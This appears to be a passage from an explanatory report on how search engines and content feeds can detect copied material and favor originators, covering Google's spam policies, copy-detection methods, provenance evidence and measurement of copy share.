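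Product reviews became another target. Many review sites use affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader buys the product. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the high-ranking reviews used affiliate links, although only a small share of product reviews on the web did. Higher-ranked pages also tended to be more optimized for search and to show more signs of low-quality text. Google's updates reduced review spam, but often only temporarily.

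The study shows that more than ten years after Panda, optimized pages still did well on searches with money at stake. Despite its title, its one year of data can't show whether search was worse than a decade earlier, and an affiliate link doesn't make a review bad. The same winter, HouseFresh, a small site that buys and tests air purifiers, complained that large magazines outranked it with recommendations that showed little evidence of testing.

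In March 2024 Google introduced policies against scaled content abuse, expired domain abuse and site reputation abuse. It later said this work had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. Google did not publish the underlying measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction was in copied content.

### Google's rules in 2026

Google defines scaled content abuse as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. The rule applies to such content "no matter how it's created", whether by a person or a language model. Google's examples include using AI to make many pages that add no value, stitching together text from other sites, and disguising scraped material by translating it or swapping in synonyms.

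Google's separate scraping policy covers sites that republish others' work to manipulate rankings without adding anything original or useful, or without even citing the source. It also covers copies with slight changes. But these policies don't require every imitator to rank below the originator. Someone who paraphrases a lab's report and adds a helpful diagram has added value, so the paraphrase can outrank the report. The policies also depend partly on the publisher's purpose, which Google has to infer.

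Google also has a rule that helps originators more directly. If a site receives many valid copyright removal requests, Google can demote the rest of its content so that people are less likely to see infringing copies instead of the originals. The requests come from owners who have identified copies of their work, which is information that text quality and engagement don't provide. The rule helps only people who notice the copying and file a request, and it doesn't protect ideas, because copyright doesn't cover them.

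On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI answers in Search. According to PPC Land, a company had been able to publish an article naming itself the best in its field and have Google's AI repeat the claim and cite the article. Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, called the tactic "remarkably simple".

AI answers also give suppliers a reason to buy brand mentions, even without a link. PPC Land reports Ray's comparison with Penguin and lists "inauthentic mentions" among the practices that Google's spam policies cover, but by late November the policy page had no rule under that name. A paid mention may be harder to detect than a paid link because the search engine has no link to discount.

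On March 24 Google released a spam update that applied worldwide and in every language. It rolled out in 19.5 hours, a record. Google did not disclose what kind of spam it targeted, so a site owner who lost traffic could not tell from the announcement whether copied text, bought links or something else was responsible. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also makes it harder for honest publishers to correct mistakes and for researchers to check the results. On April 13 Google added a rule against sites that interfere with the browser's back button, though this has little to do with ranking.

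### The European dispute over site reputation

Google generally assumes that a new page matches the overall quality of its site. This is reasonable for the same reason that a feed uses an account's history to place its next post. But it also lets a site rent out its reputation. In one of Google's examples, a medical site hosts an advertiser's low-quality page about the best casinos, and the page ranks better than it would on its own. People in the trade call this parasite SEO (search engine optimization).

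Google began taking manual action against site reputation abuse in May 2024. Publishers objected that the policy also penalized legitimate business. MLex's *Google’s 'site reputation abuse' policy infringes EU's DMA, publishers say* (2025) reports that several European media associations complained in April 2025 of inconsistent penalties and a lack of transparency. Kirkwood's *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy* (2025) relays examples from Richard Reeves, who runs a trade association for online publishers. One publisher moved its coupon work from outside suppliers to in-house staff, but still received a penalty and never recovered the traffic. Others did not know how much freelance work Google would accept.

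On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google under the Digital Markets Act, which sets extra duties for the largest platforms. The law requires Google to treat businesses fairly, reasonably and without discrimination, both in access to its search engine and in ranking. Google risked a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Thomas Höppner, the complainants' lawyer, accused Google of launching its own coupon services right after penalizing rivals. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Land, Google replied that the policy keeps deceptive sites from outranking those that compete "on the merits with their own content".

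Originators had conflicting interests. A newspaper's coupon pages may help pay for its reporting, while a small site that tests products itself may lose readers to a rented page on a famous domain.

Google offered to change its spam policy in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), published on August 28, announced different treatments inside and outside the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) from August 30. Outside the EEA, a manual action still directly affects how the offending section of a site ranks. The penalty does not apply for people searching inside the EEA, where Google may instead separate the section from its host so that, over time, the section ranks on its own merits.

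Citizen Digital's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* reports that a Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy". But Google still reviews sites under the same criteria everywhere, and only the consequences differ. Reviewers consider whether a section matches the host's design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears on other sites. None of these is decisive alone. Google would probably accept a freelancer's cooking section with interviews made for the host site, even if the freelancer also writes for competitors. Outside the EEA, it would probably act against an unsigned article in a business publication if the article duplicated a marketplace's text about CBD oil.

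The European treatment is attractive because it aims to remove only the borrowed advantage. If Google misjudges an honest coupon section, that section can still rank on its own quality. The treatment deters abuse less, though, because an advertiser who gets caught ends up roughly where it would have been without the host, minus the fee. Google also says a separated section does not lose the host's ranking signals immediately, so the advertiser may keep part of the benefit for some time. *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, treats the change as a cost of the European law.

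Researchers could now measure how much the penalty adds. The same page can be subject to a manual action in one region and to separation in the other, so they could run identical searches from both regions and compare where it ranks, starting with data from before August 30.

### What a recommender can use

A signal can favor originators only as long as it costs imitators more to obtain. This was true of links in 1998, but link farms reduced the cost of a link to that of hosting a page. A designer can estimate how much an imitator would have to spend to raise each term in a ranking score by one unit. Likes from new accounts are easy to fake. Repeated viewing by people with years of ordinary activity is harder to fake, but an imitator can still earn it with a stolen video.

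Recommenders could also use trusted seeds, with some changes. A platform could vet a few hundred accounts in many fields and let trust spread through the accounts they follow or credit. If that trust determined who received trial traffic, newcomers would get none, just as sites without incoming links got no TrustRank. Using trust to decide whose reactions count most would be safer. A potter with no followers could then gain from the reactions of trusted viewers during her trial. TrustRank's 178 original seeds all had established owners, and trust spreads to whatever those owners link to, so a platform's seeds should include small creators as well as institutions.

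Designers will need to keep revising whatever signals they choose. Google took its first manual actions against site reputation abuse two months after announcing the policy, but it was still developing automated detection in 2025. A platform that introduces a rule to favor originators therefore needs staff to enforce it by hand at first, and a budget to repeat its audits after suppliers adapt.

The problem is harder in feeds than on the web because likes don't identify sources. A person who links to a page has usually chosen it over others, and writers often link to their sources. A viewer who likes the rabbit video creates no link to Krogstad's dance. Running PageRank or TrustRank on likes would spread trust to popular copies as readily as to originals, unless the platform first connected each copy to its source.

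Late corrections also help less in a feed than in web search. A useful web page can attract visitors for years, so a correction after three months still helps its author, but a short video may get most of its views within days. After that, a review can only take money or followers back from the imitator.

Platforms have some advantages over a search engine. They host the videos, record when each one arrived, and often know which accounts share a bank account. They can also withhold payment while they investigate, whereas Google can lower a site's ranking but can't recover what the site earned from advertisers elsewhere. But an upload time shows only when a file reached that platform, so an imitator who takes a video from Douyin can still be the first to post it on TikTok.

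## Identifying copies and establishing who published first

To rank the potter's glazing video above an aggregator's upload of it, a platform has to recognize that the two are the same work and that hers came first. It also needs a rule for how much a later item can take from an earlier one before the later item counts as a copy, because many imitators change what they take.

### What counts as a copy

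A copy takes most of its value from someone else's earlier item. The table applies that definition to eight degrees of borrowing, starting with the closest.

| Later item | What it keeps from the earlier one | Copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact re-upload | Everything | Yes |
| Light edit, such as a crop or a change of speed | Nearly everything | Yes |
| Translation | Everything except the language | Usually |
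| AI remake with a new face | Words, music, movements or setting | Usually |
| Paraphrase | Facts and argument, in new words | Usually |
| Borrowed format | The recipe | Usually not |
| Shared style | The general look or sound | No |
| Independent arrival at the same idea | Nothing | No |

A platform can sometimes measure how much of an imitation's value came from the original. In the hypothetical dancing rabbit test, 120,000 people finished the rabbit video and 100,000 finished the original under equal conditions, so about five sixths of the rabbit video's value came from Krogstad's dance.

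Even a light edit can make a large difference to an item's success. "Run Run River", which reached No. 2 on Shazam in spring 2026, was a sped-up version of a 2019 single by the reggae band Stick Figure, with an altered lead vocal and a dance beat. *‘We were just being ripped off’* (Brown, 2026) reports that it drew tens of millions of plays without crediting the band. The new beat may explain why the song went viral seven years after its release, but most of what listeners heard was the band's work.

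Many people can use the same format or style without copying any particular work. Indicator's *Fake verdicts, fake lawyers* describes YouTube channels that saw courtroom footage doing well and started posting fabricated trials. These videos may deceive viewers, but a rule against deception covers that better than a rule against copying.

The country singer Tony Justice spent almost two decades building an audience for his trucking songs. Hight (2026) reports in *After fighting for independent music careers, they face another obstacle* that AI apps can now produce songs that sound just like his. He has joined class actions against AI music companies. He may well lose listeners to such songs, but a ranking system that treated a style as property would also have to rank him below whoever first sang country music that way.

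**Memes.** People post memes expecting others to reuse them, so a meme template is a format. Writing a new caption for it makes a new joke, but re-uploading someone else's captioned version is copying.

**Reaction videos.** A reaction video shows someone else's footage alongside the reactor, so a detector that looks for shared footage should flag it. It is a copy if the reactor adds nothing new, as when they watch in silence, but not if they stop the footage every few seconds to dispute it. Creators care about this distinction. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analyzed 135 videos about copyright enforcement on YouTube, in which creators criticized claims that ignored fair use, the American rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

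**Translations.** When an imitator dubs a Douyin video for TikTok, both the original and the dubbing contribute value, because the video would have few viewers there without the dubbing and none without the original. A platform can judge the translator's contribution by asking what viewers would have lost without it. The translator added little if another account or the platform's own dubbing tool would soon have produced much the same translation, but added more if they rewrote the jokes for a new audience. The platform can label a translation as a copy to identify whose work it is based on and still decide to show it to viewers.

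A paraphrase and an independent discovery can look alike. The best evidence of copying is a shared detail that the subject doesn't require. Two potters who discover the same glaze will both mention the firing temperature, but they are unlikely to stumble over the same word. The AI character that told Julia Jasunas's joke, for example, kept her "ums" and "ahs". If independent creators matched on any one such detail a quarter of the time, they would match on ten unrelated details about once in a million cases.

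Impersonation needs a separate rule, because an impersonator may write new material. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used AI voices and redrawn lips to make real influencers appear to read political scripts. Their 3,201 videos drew 22.1 million views. *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that a loophole in music distribution made it easy to exploit a real artist's name. In both cases, the impersonator took someone's identity and the audience that came with it, whether or not the words or music were new.

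### Matching text

A million articles form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. Andrei Broder devised it in the 1990s to find duplicate pages for the search engine AltaVista.

The method breaks each text into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words. The similarity of two texts, J, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts combined. A hash function turns every sequence into a random-looking number, and the system keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every sequence in the combined set is equally likely to produce the smallest number, so the two texts have the same smallest number with probability J.

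Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each text a list of 100 numbers. The system divides the list into 20 bands of 5 and compares two texts only if all five numbers match in at least one band. One band matches with probability J⁵, so the chance of flagging the pair is

1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

| Similarity J | Chance of flagging the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

The system can look up matching bands in an index, so it doesn't have to examine most of the 500 billion pairs. A closer comparison then removes the false matches.

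MinHash catches re-uploads and light edits but misses texts in which an imitator has replaced many words. Changing one word in ten breaks about half of the five-word sequences. J then falls to one third, and the system flags the pair only about 8% of the time. A language model that rewrites every sentence leaves even fewer sequences intact.

Embeddings can find these paraphrases because they capture meaning as well as wording. Most of the machine rewrites made by Dai and colleagues stayed very close to their originals. But two reporters at the same press conference also write similar articles, so high similarity alone doesn't prove copying.

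A slower check could then use a language model to list the facts in both articles, and the platform would look up where each fact first appeared. If the later article contains six facts that only the earlier one had published, and cites no other source for them, it is probably a paraphrase. This would work well against sites like the one 404 Media built with ChatGPT as a demonstration, which copied stories from WIRED, The Verge and 404 Media itself. It would work less well if the imitator blended many sources.

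### Matching images and video

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that stays almost the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. One simple version shrinks a video frame to a grid of gray pixels, nine wide and eight high, and records whether each pixel is brighter than the one to its right. This gives eight bits per row and 64 in all. A system might treat two frames as matching if their fingerprints differ by at most 10 bits.

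If the bits were random, two unrelated frames would match about once in 100 million comparisons, so a platform that compared a new frame with a billion stored ones would get about ten false matches. Real frames produce more, because many are nearly blank or show similar scenes. Cropping or mirroring can change so many bits that the system misses a true copy.

Perceptual hashes catch some AI remakes by accident. If a remake replaces a small dancer in a kitchen with a small rabbit and leaves the kitchen unchanged, most of the hash's 64 comparisons may come out the same. If the new character fills the screen, or the tool redraws the background, the hashes probably won't match.

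Learned descriptors are more robust. Engineers train a neural network on pictures paired with edited versions, until each picture lies close to its edited version in the embedding space and far from other pictures. A copy detector needs a different embedding from a recommender, because it has to keep two potters' glazing videos apart, while the recommender has to place them close together.

*The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Pizzi, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2023) describes the main public competition of that period. Teams had to find which of 8,015 test videos contained footage from a collection of about 40,000 videos. Only 1,840 did, and the organizers had altered the copied footage with two to five edits, such as crops, overlays and speed changes. They also included pairs that only looked like copies, such as videos of two different cyclists filmed in the same place.

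The winning team scored 87.2% for detecting copies, compared with 60.5% for the organizers' baseline, and 91.5% for also locating the copied segments. The score combines completeness with freedom from false alarms. With N pairs ranked from most to least certain, it is

Σ P(i) · (R(i) − R(i−1))

P(i) is the share of the first i pairs that are real copies, and R(i) is the share of all copies found among those pairs. Suppose there are two copies, and a system ranks one first, an honest video second, and the other copy third. Its score is 83%. A platform using that list could catch both copies but wrongly flag the honest video, or catch only the first copy and flag no honest videos. A score of 87.2% therefore doesn't mean that the system catches 87.2% of copies.

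The hardest edits mixed footage from several videos, cropped the frame or placed the video inside a screenshot, while changes of speed were among the easiest. Two of the top three teams also trained classifiers to recognize edited videos. Pizzi and colleagues say this exploited a quirk of the dataset and would not be realistic in practice. The organizers had removed all sound and blurred people until they were unrecognizable, so we can learn little from the results about remakes that keep the sound and change the person.

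In *The Effects of Short Video-Sharing Services on Video Copy Detection*, Yanagi, Okamoto and colleagues (2024) cut an existing collection into clips of 10 to 60 seconds. One standard method found 52% of copied segments with 10-second clips and 68% with 60-second clips. But deciding whether a whole clip was a copy became easier as clips got shorter, probably because they contained less unrelated footage. The second result is encouraging for short-video feeds, which mainly need to identify whether a clip is a copy.

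Reused footage can also appear in compilations. *Contrastive learning for video reuse detection* (Biswas and Cann, October 2026) tested whether a network could identify the sources of compilations made from 125 stock clips, with each compilation joining excerpts from six clips. The method keeps a frame only if it looks different from every frame already kept. This discards more than 90% of frames and cuts the comparisons between two videos to about 1% of the original number.

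The average balanced accuracy exceeded 0.95. This measure averages the share of true sources found and the share of other clips correctly rejected. Because the method found nearly every true source, a balanced accuracy of 0.95 would mean rejecting about 90% of the other 119 clips, leaving about 12 false matches for every 6 true ones. Biswas and Cann accept extra matches because they expect a person to review them, but a platform that demotes videos automatically can't rely on that review.

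Dark scenes, heavy edits, changed aspect ratios and picture-in-picture (which affects reaction videos) all caused problems. Biswas and Cann also left out clips that uploaders had labeled AI-generated, so the 0.95 doesn't show how the method would handle remakes.

*Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) describes how changes in style and motion can make generated frames drift away from any real reference. Its method averages information across a video's frames and compares the result with reference images grouped by concept. The test used 50 copyrighted concepts and 50 invented ones. Different video generators produced the two groups, which may have made them easier to tell apart, and famous characters are also easier to recognize than an unknown potter's hands.

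### Searching for what a remake keeps

An AI remake usually changes one part of a video and leaves others unchanged, so a platform can compare the words, sound and movements separately from the picture.

Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) covers accounts that repeat a creator's exact words under an AI-generated face and voice. One such copy drew more than 200,000 views. Beschizza (2025) says in *TikTok flooded with deepfake copies of real creators' videos* that the new face and voice help these accounts avoid automated enforcement. But the words are unchanged, so a platform could transcribe both videos and compare the transcripts with MinHash.

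Transcription errors make it harder to match transcripts. If the software mistranscribes 3% of words in each video, the two transcripts will differ in about 6% of words, and the settings above will flag only about 74% of perfect copies. Using three-word sequences instead of five raises the rate to about 98% but also produces more false matches. 新京报 reports that Instagram is developing a way to recognize copies that keep the lines or jokes and replace only the picture.

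Remakes that copy music or movement need other kinds of comparison. The fake guitarists used Sophie Lloyd's own music, so an audio fingerprint could have linked them to her. Krogstad's dance has no words, but software can track the dancers' joints in two videos and compare their movements. That would also match everyone who takes part in a popular dance challenge, so the platform would have to check for other shared details, such as camera movements.

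Imitators also copy from one medium to another. Passionfruit's *YouTube Plagiarists Finally Get Their Reckoning in Latest Viral Video* covers a four-hour video in which the video essayist Harris Brewis alleged that several YouTube channels had plagiarized authors and journalists. Detecting this kind of copying automatically requires comparing video transcripts with books and articles, most of which the platform doesn't host.

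An imitator can defeat any one of these checks by changing the part it examines. Changing the words, sound, movements and setting together takes more effort today, though AI tools may soon make it routine. A remake that changes all four would be closer to a paraphrase or a borrowed format, and the platform would have to judge it as one.

### Fingerprint registries

YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with reference files supplied by rights holders. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, collect its advertising income or track it. A registry like this makes matching easier because the platform compares new uploads with a known list instead of everything ever posted.

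But a registry contains only what someone has registered. YouTube gives direct access to Content ID mainly to owners of large catalogs, so the potter would probably need an intermediary. Because Content ID relies on fingerprints, it may also miss a remake with new sound and pictures. And the system has to assume that whoever registered the reference file owns it, which imitators can exploit.

Techdirt's *YouTuber Copyright Struck After Others Layer AI Voiceovers On Video Game Music* describes a case in which several people laid AI voiceovers on music from the game Silent Hill 2 and apparently set up automatic enforcement for the result. A YouTuber who had posted himself playing the game then received two copyright claims. The match was real, because both videos contained the same music, but the claimants had taken it from the game.

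The folk musician Murphy Campbell received similar claims over songs in the public domain, one of which dates to at least the 1870s. Daily AI News' *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes* reports that the distributor Vydia later released the claims and banned the uploader. Vydia said that 0.02% of its more than six million Content ID claims were found to be invalid. That is about 1,200 claims, not counting any false ones that nobody successfully disputed.

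### Evidence of who came first

A platform's upload log is hard for users to falsify, but it has to record when the content was added, not just when the post was created. Otherwise someone could publish an empty page today, paste in another person's article next month and appear to be the earlier source. The dates a website prints on its articles are weaker evidence, because the publisher can set them to anything. People can also edit the creation date stored in a photo or video file.

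Search engines keep their own record of when their crawler first found each page, but that time depends on how often the crawler visits the site. Suppose a lab publishes a result on Monday, and the crawler visits its small website only on Fridays. A content farm paraphrases the result on Wednesday, and the crawler finds the paraphrase within the hour. The search engine would then record the paraphrase two days before the original.

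The search engine can avoid this mistake by treating each publication time as a range. The lab's page appeared sometime between the search engine's visits on the previous Friday and this Friday. The farm's page appeared during a one-hour period on Wednesday. These ranges overlap, so the order is unknown, and the search engine should look for other evidence. If the lab had notified the search engine on Monday, its range would have ended before Wednesday, showing that the lab published first.

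Copying between platforms creates a similar problem, since TikTok's log doesn't record when a video first appeared on Douyin. Platforms could exchange fingerprints and first upload times without sharing the videos. Creators could also send a hash of the finished file to an independent timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the current time. This proves that the file existed by then, though not who made it. An imitator can timestamp a stolen video too, so timestamping helps originators only if they do it before they publish.

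Working material is better evidence of authorship. Hypebot's *AI Music Disputes Need More Than a Label* (2026) advises musicians to keep source files and version histories. The potter could produce the unedited footage from before and after her published clip, which an aggregator who downloaded the clip would not have. But generative AI can make convincing fake drafts, so a reviewer should prefer material that an independent party received before the dispute began.

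**Signed provenance records.** The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains a standard for recording a file's history. A camera or editing program attaches a record of what it did, the earlier files it used and a hash of the content, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Anyone can then check whether the record or the content has changed since it was signed.

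The record of earlier files is the most useful part for ranking. If reskinning tools filled it in accurately, the rabbit video would carry a signed reference to Krogstad's. But an imitator can choose a tool that keeps no record, or remove the record by filming the screen. If the camera follows the standard, filming the screen also produces a new, valid record, because the camera did make that recording.

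A designer can count a valid provenance record as evidence for the person who holds it, especially if it includes an independent timestamp. A missing record shouldn't count against anyone, since many honest uploads lack one. Even a valid record can't establish that an idea was new, because the standard tracks files rather than ideas.

### When the copier claims to be the owner

In October 2026, YouTube removed a recording by the musician Samantha Shokin after a company called Media Nov Records filed a copyright complaint. Gault (2026) documents the dispute in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*. Shokin had recorded a 50-second version of a Bulgarian folk song during the pandemic, put it on SoundCloud, and uploaded it to YouTube two years later. Her two counterclaims failed. YouTube told her to contact Media Nov Records as the copyright holder, but the company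 didn't answer her.

TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reports that after 404 Media contacted Media Nov, the company asked Shokin for original audio files and publication dates. Minutes later it withdrew its removal request, saying her video had received no views, although it had about 125,000. The video returned about a day later.

Media Nov's website dates the company to 1996, but corporate records place its founding in 2025. This doesn't disprove its claim, because a new company can own old music. Media Nov also said it held certain rights to the musical content, and mentioned an arrangement that the composer Philip Koutev popularized in 1963. Rights in an arrangement are separate from rights in a recording, so a platform has to establish what a claimant says it owns before using dates to judge the claim.

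Media Nov never said which work in its catalog had triggered the complaint. It may have been a song that sampled Shokin's voice, which the company Loopmasters had sold in a sample pack without knowing that it was hers. Dozens of songs had used the sample. If someone registered one of them, an automatic system could have mistaken her original for a copy. There is no direct evidence of this, but a registry that accepts music made from samples has to guard against it.

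People can also file false claims to make money. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* describes a man whose complaints led YouTube to take down the channel of Monitori, a news outlet. He offered to withdraw them for $380 per video. YouTube later restored the channel.

These cases suggest asking the claimant for evidence before acting, and for the same kinds of evidence the accused would have to provide. The platform can also check its own log. If the challenged video was uploaded before any known version of the claimant's work, a person should review the case before the video is removed. Clear re-uploads could still go through the faster process.

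### How accurate detection has to be

In the example of the $1,500 hit, the first copy would earn $750. Suppose the platform catches it with probability p before it earns anything, and the imitator loses only the cost of making it, c. The average profit is (1 − p) · 750 − c, so copying loses money when

p > 1 − c / 750

| Cost of a copy | Detection rate needed | Copies that can escape |
|---|---|---|
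| $375 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| $100 | 86.7% | 1 in 7.5 |
| $10 | 98.7% | 1 in 75 |
| $1 | 99.87% | 1 in 750 |

The 87.2% from the 2023 challenge is close to the 86.7% needed for a $100 copy, but the two numbers measure different things.

Detection that is slightly imperfect can lose most of its benefit. If 99% of copies are detected, an imitator has to make 100 copies at $1 each to get one through. Each surviving copy therefore costs $100, as it would if there were no detection and copies cost $100 to make. About 14 copies survive, so the originator gets only about $100 of the $1,500, after spending $1,000 on her ten videos.

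The platform also has to determine which of the matching items was published first. If it recognizes 99.9% of copies and correctly identifies the earlier version in 99.9% of those cases, it stops only 99.8% of copies, which is too few when a copy costs $1. Mistaking a copy for the original is especially harmful because it demotes the originator and promotes the imitator.

Detection also has to be fast. If the $1,500 comes from a million views, a $1 copy recovers its cost after about 670 views. Detection that regularly came later than that would not deter the imitator, even if it caught every copy, unless the platform took back the money or imposed some other penalty.

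Catching more copies usually means flagging more originals. Biswas and Cann cite YouTube's figure of 20 million uploads a day. If 5% were copies and a detector flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would wrongly flag 19,000 videos a day.

Most uploads never get many views, so the platform can run checks that need little computation on all of them and save the more demanding checks for videos that are about to spread. In Zou and Xu's illustration, a video has 600 trial views by the time it can leave the second pool, just under the 670 that a $1 copy needs. If 1% of uploads got that far, the platform would have to examine 200,000 videos a day with its best methods. At the same error rate and the same share of copies, it would wrongly flag about 190 of them, few enough for people to review before the platform acts.

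## Measuring how much copied material a feed delivers

A platform that can match copies to their originals can also count the views each gets. Without those counts, nobody can tell whether a change to the ranking score shifted views toward originators.

### What to count

The broadest measure is the copy share of impressions, which is the number of times the feed showed a copy divided by the number of times it showed any item. The copy share of uploads is easier to compute, but it can overstate or understate how much copied material the feed delivers. Half of all uploads could be copies that almost nobody sees, or a few hundred popular copies could make up a tenth of impressions.

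A second measure follows a single work. If the original has v₀ views and its copies have v₁ to vₙ, then

originator's share = v₀ / (v₀ + v₁ + … + vₙ)

Here are invented figures for three videos that someone copied:

| Work | Views of the original | Views of all copies | Originator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 600,000 | 25% |
| B | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| C | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

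Originals got only 33% of all 910,000 views, even though the average of the three shares is 68%. Imitators go after hits, so a platform that reports only the average will hide the cases where copying does the most damage. It should report both numbers and leave out works that nobody copied, since their 100% shares would outweigh the rest. It should also track the original's own views, because a copy that finds a new audience in another country lowers the originator's share without reducing her views.

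The third measure is the time until a copy overtakes its source in total views. An average is a poor summary because most originals are never overtaken. Suppose copies overtake 10 out of 100 originals on the first day and 30 on the seventh. After a rule change, they overtake 8 on the first day and 4 on the seventh. The average time drops from 5.5 days to 3, which looks worse, even though the number of overtaken originals drops from 40 to 12. Reporting the share of originals overtaken within one day, one week and one month avoids this problem.

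### Correcting for detector errors

All three measures depend on a detector that misses some copies and flags some originals. If the platform knows how often each error occurs, it can correct the total. Let π be the true copy share of impressions, r the recall (the fraction of copy impressions that the detector flags) and e the false positive rate (the fraction of other impressions that it flags). The flag rate f is then

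f = r · π + e · (1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (f − e) / (r − e)

With 90% recall, 2% false positives and a flag rate of 6.4%, the true share of impressions that go to copies is (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 5%. Out of 1,000 impressions, 50 go to copies, and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 19 of the other 950, so 19 of the 64 flags, about 30%, are wrong. The corrected total can still be accurate because the formula removes the expected number of false flags, but it doesn't identify which flags are false. A detector that is good enough for tracking a feed may therefore be too unreliable for punishing accounts.

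When copies are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate. If that rate is 1% instead of 2%, the same number of flags implies a true share of 6.1%, and if it is 3%, the implied share is 3.9%. Testing the detector on 1,000 known originals would measure a 2% false positive rate to within about 0.9 percentage points, so most of the range from 3.9% to 6.1% would remain possible.

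Recall is harder to keep up to date because suppliers change it. Suppose imitators learn to disguise their copies and recall falls from 90% to 60%, while copies still get 5% of impressions. The flag rate drops to 4.9%. An engineer who still uses the old recall will calculate a copy share of 3.3% and report that copying has fallen by a third.

To catch this, people have to check a random sample of impressions by hand every few weeks, including impressions that the detector did not flag. In the original example, only about 5 in 1,000 unflagged impressions are missed copies, so a small sample may contain none. Reviewers can find more by oversampling items that scored just below the detector's threshold, as long as they then weight the results to correct for it. They should also sample impressions instead of uploads, because one wrongly flagged video with ten million views distorts the copy share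 more than thousands of wrongly flagged videos that nobody watched.

Missed copies also make the originator's share look too high. If an original has 600,000 views and its known copies have 300,000, the originator's share appears to be 67%, just enough for the creator in the $1,500 example to break even. If the detector found only 60% of the copies' views, the real share is 55% and she is losing money.

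### What the published figures can support

Most available figures measure AI-generated material rather than copies. Kapwing, which sells video editing tools, opened one new account on YouTube and one on TikTok and classified the first 500 videos each account received. Its *AI Slop Report*, with data from October 2025, counted 104 AI-generated videos among the 500 YouTube Shorts (21%). *The TikTok AI Slop Report* counted 294 among the 500 TikTok videos (59%) in May 2026.

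A single account is weak evidence about new users in general, because TikTok chooses a new account's videos partly by location and language and starts reacting to the account's behavior within those 500 videos. The comparison between the platforms is weaker still, because the tests were seven months apart and the TikTok count explicitly included low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voiceovers. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* adds that Kapwing has a commercial interest in human-made content and that its manual classification was subjective.

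The bigger problem for measuring copying is that Kapwing's reviewers looked for signs of AI, so the share of copies among the same 500 videos could be well above or below 59%. Someone would have to search for each video's source to find out.

Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos on TikTok's tag pages. AI slop made up 57.4% of the videos in Kids and 1.3% in Fashion. That gap is a good reason to report any measure by category as well as for the whole platform, even though tag pages aren't the feed.

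Instagram (2026) announced on April 30 that 75% of its recommendations in the US now come from original posts. Taken at face value, this means up to a quarter of recommendations went to unoriginal posts, about two years after the company first limited the reach of aggregators' reels. But Instagram did not explain how it measured the figure, which leaves out posts from accounts that people follow. Its definition of original also includes other people's clips and meme templates if the edits add something meaningful. If the remaining 25% is the raw flag rate of a detector with, hypothetically, 60% recall and a 2% false positive rate, the true unoriginal share would be about 40%. Nobody can rule out those error rates without knowing the real ones. Instagram also said that original content "continues to grow" but gave no earlier percentage, so the announcement doesn't show whether its rules worked.

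Lifetime view totals can be misleading, as with the YouTube network that DFRLab described in March 2026. Its 26 channels had more than 1.8 billion views, but one channel accounted for over a billion of them. The total also includes views of videos that the older channels posted before they turned to AI-generated politics. DFRLab did find direct evidence of reuse. Near-identical videos appeared on several channels, and some videos on one channel still carried another's branding. But if one operator ran all the channels, these were duplicates of its own work, and no outside originator lost anything to them. A copy detector would have to group channels by operator to distinguish such duplicates from copies of other people's work.

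**Music services.** Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes upload and listening figures. Wendel (2026), writing for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These make up more than half of new tracks on peak days, but only 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that proportion still held, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

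The figures show that AI music's share of uploads and its exposure can differ widely. They don't establish that listeners reject AI music, because Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations, and any new track competes with decades of older music.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports a much larger number. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This is the share of people reached, and one track is enough to include someone. If each person had 500 tracks in their playlists and the AI tracks were scattered at random, about one AI track in every 600 would be enough to reach 57% of people. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users believed they had no such tracks, so asking listeners would not have revealed this.

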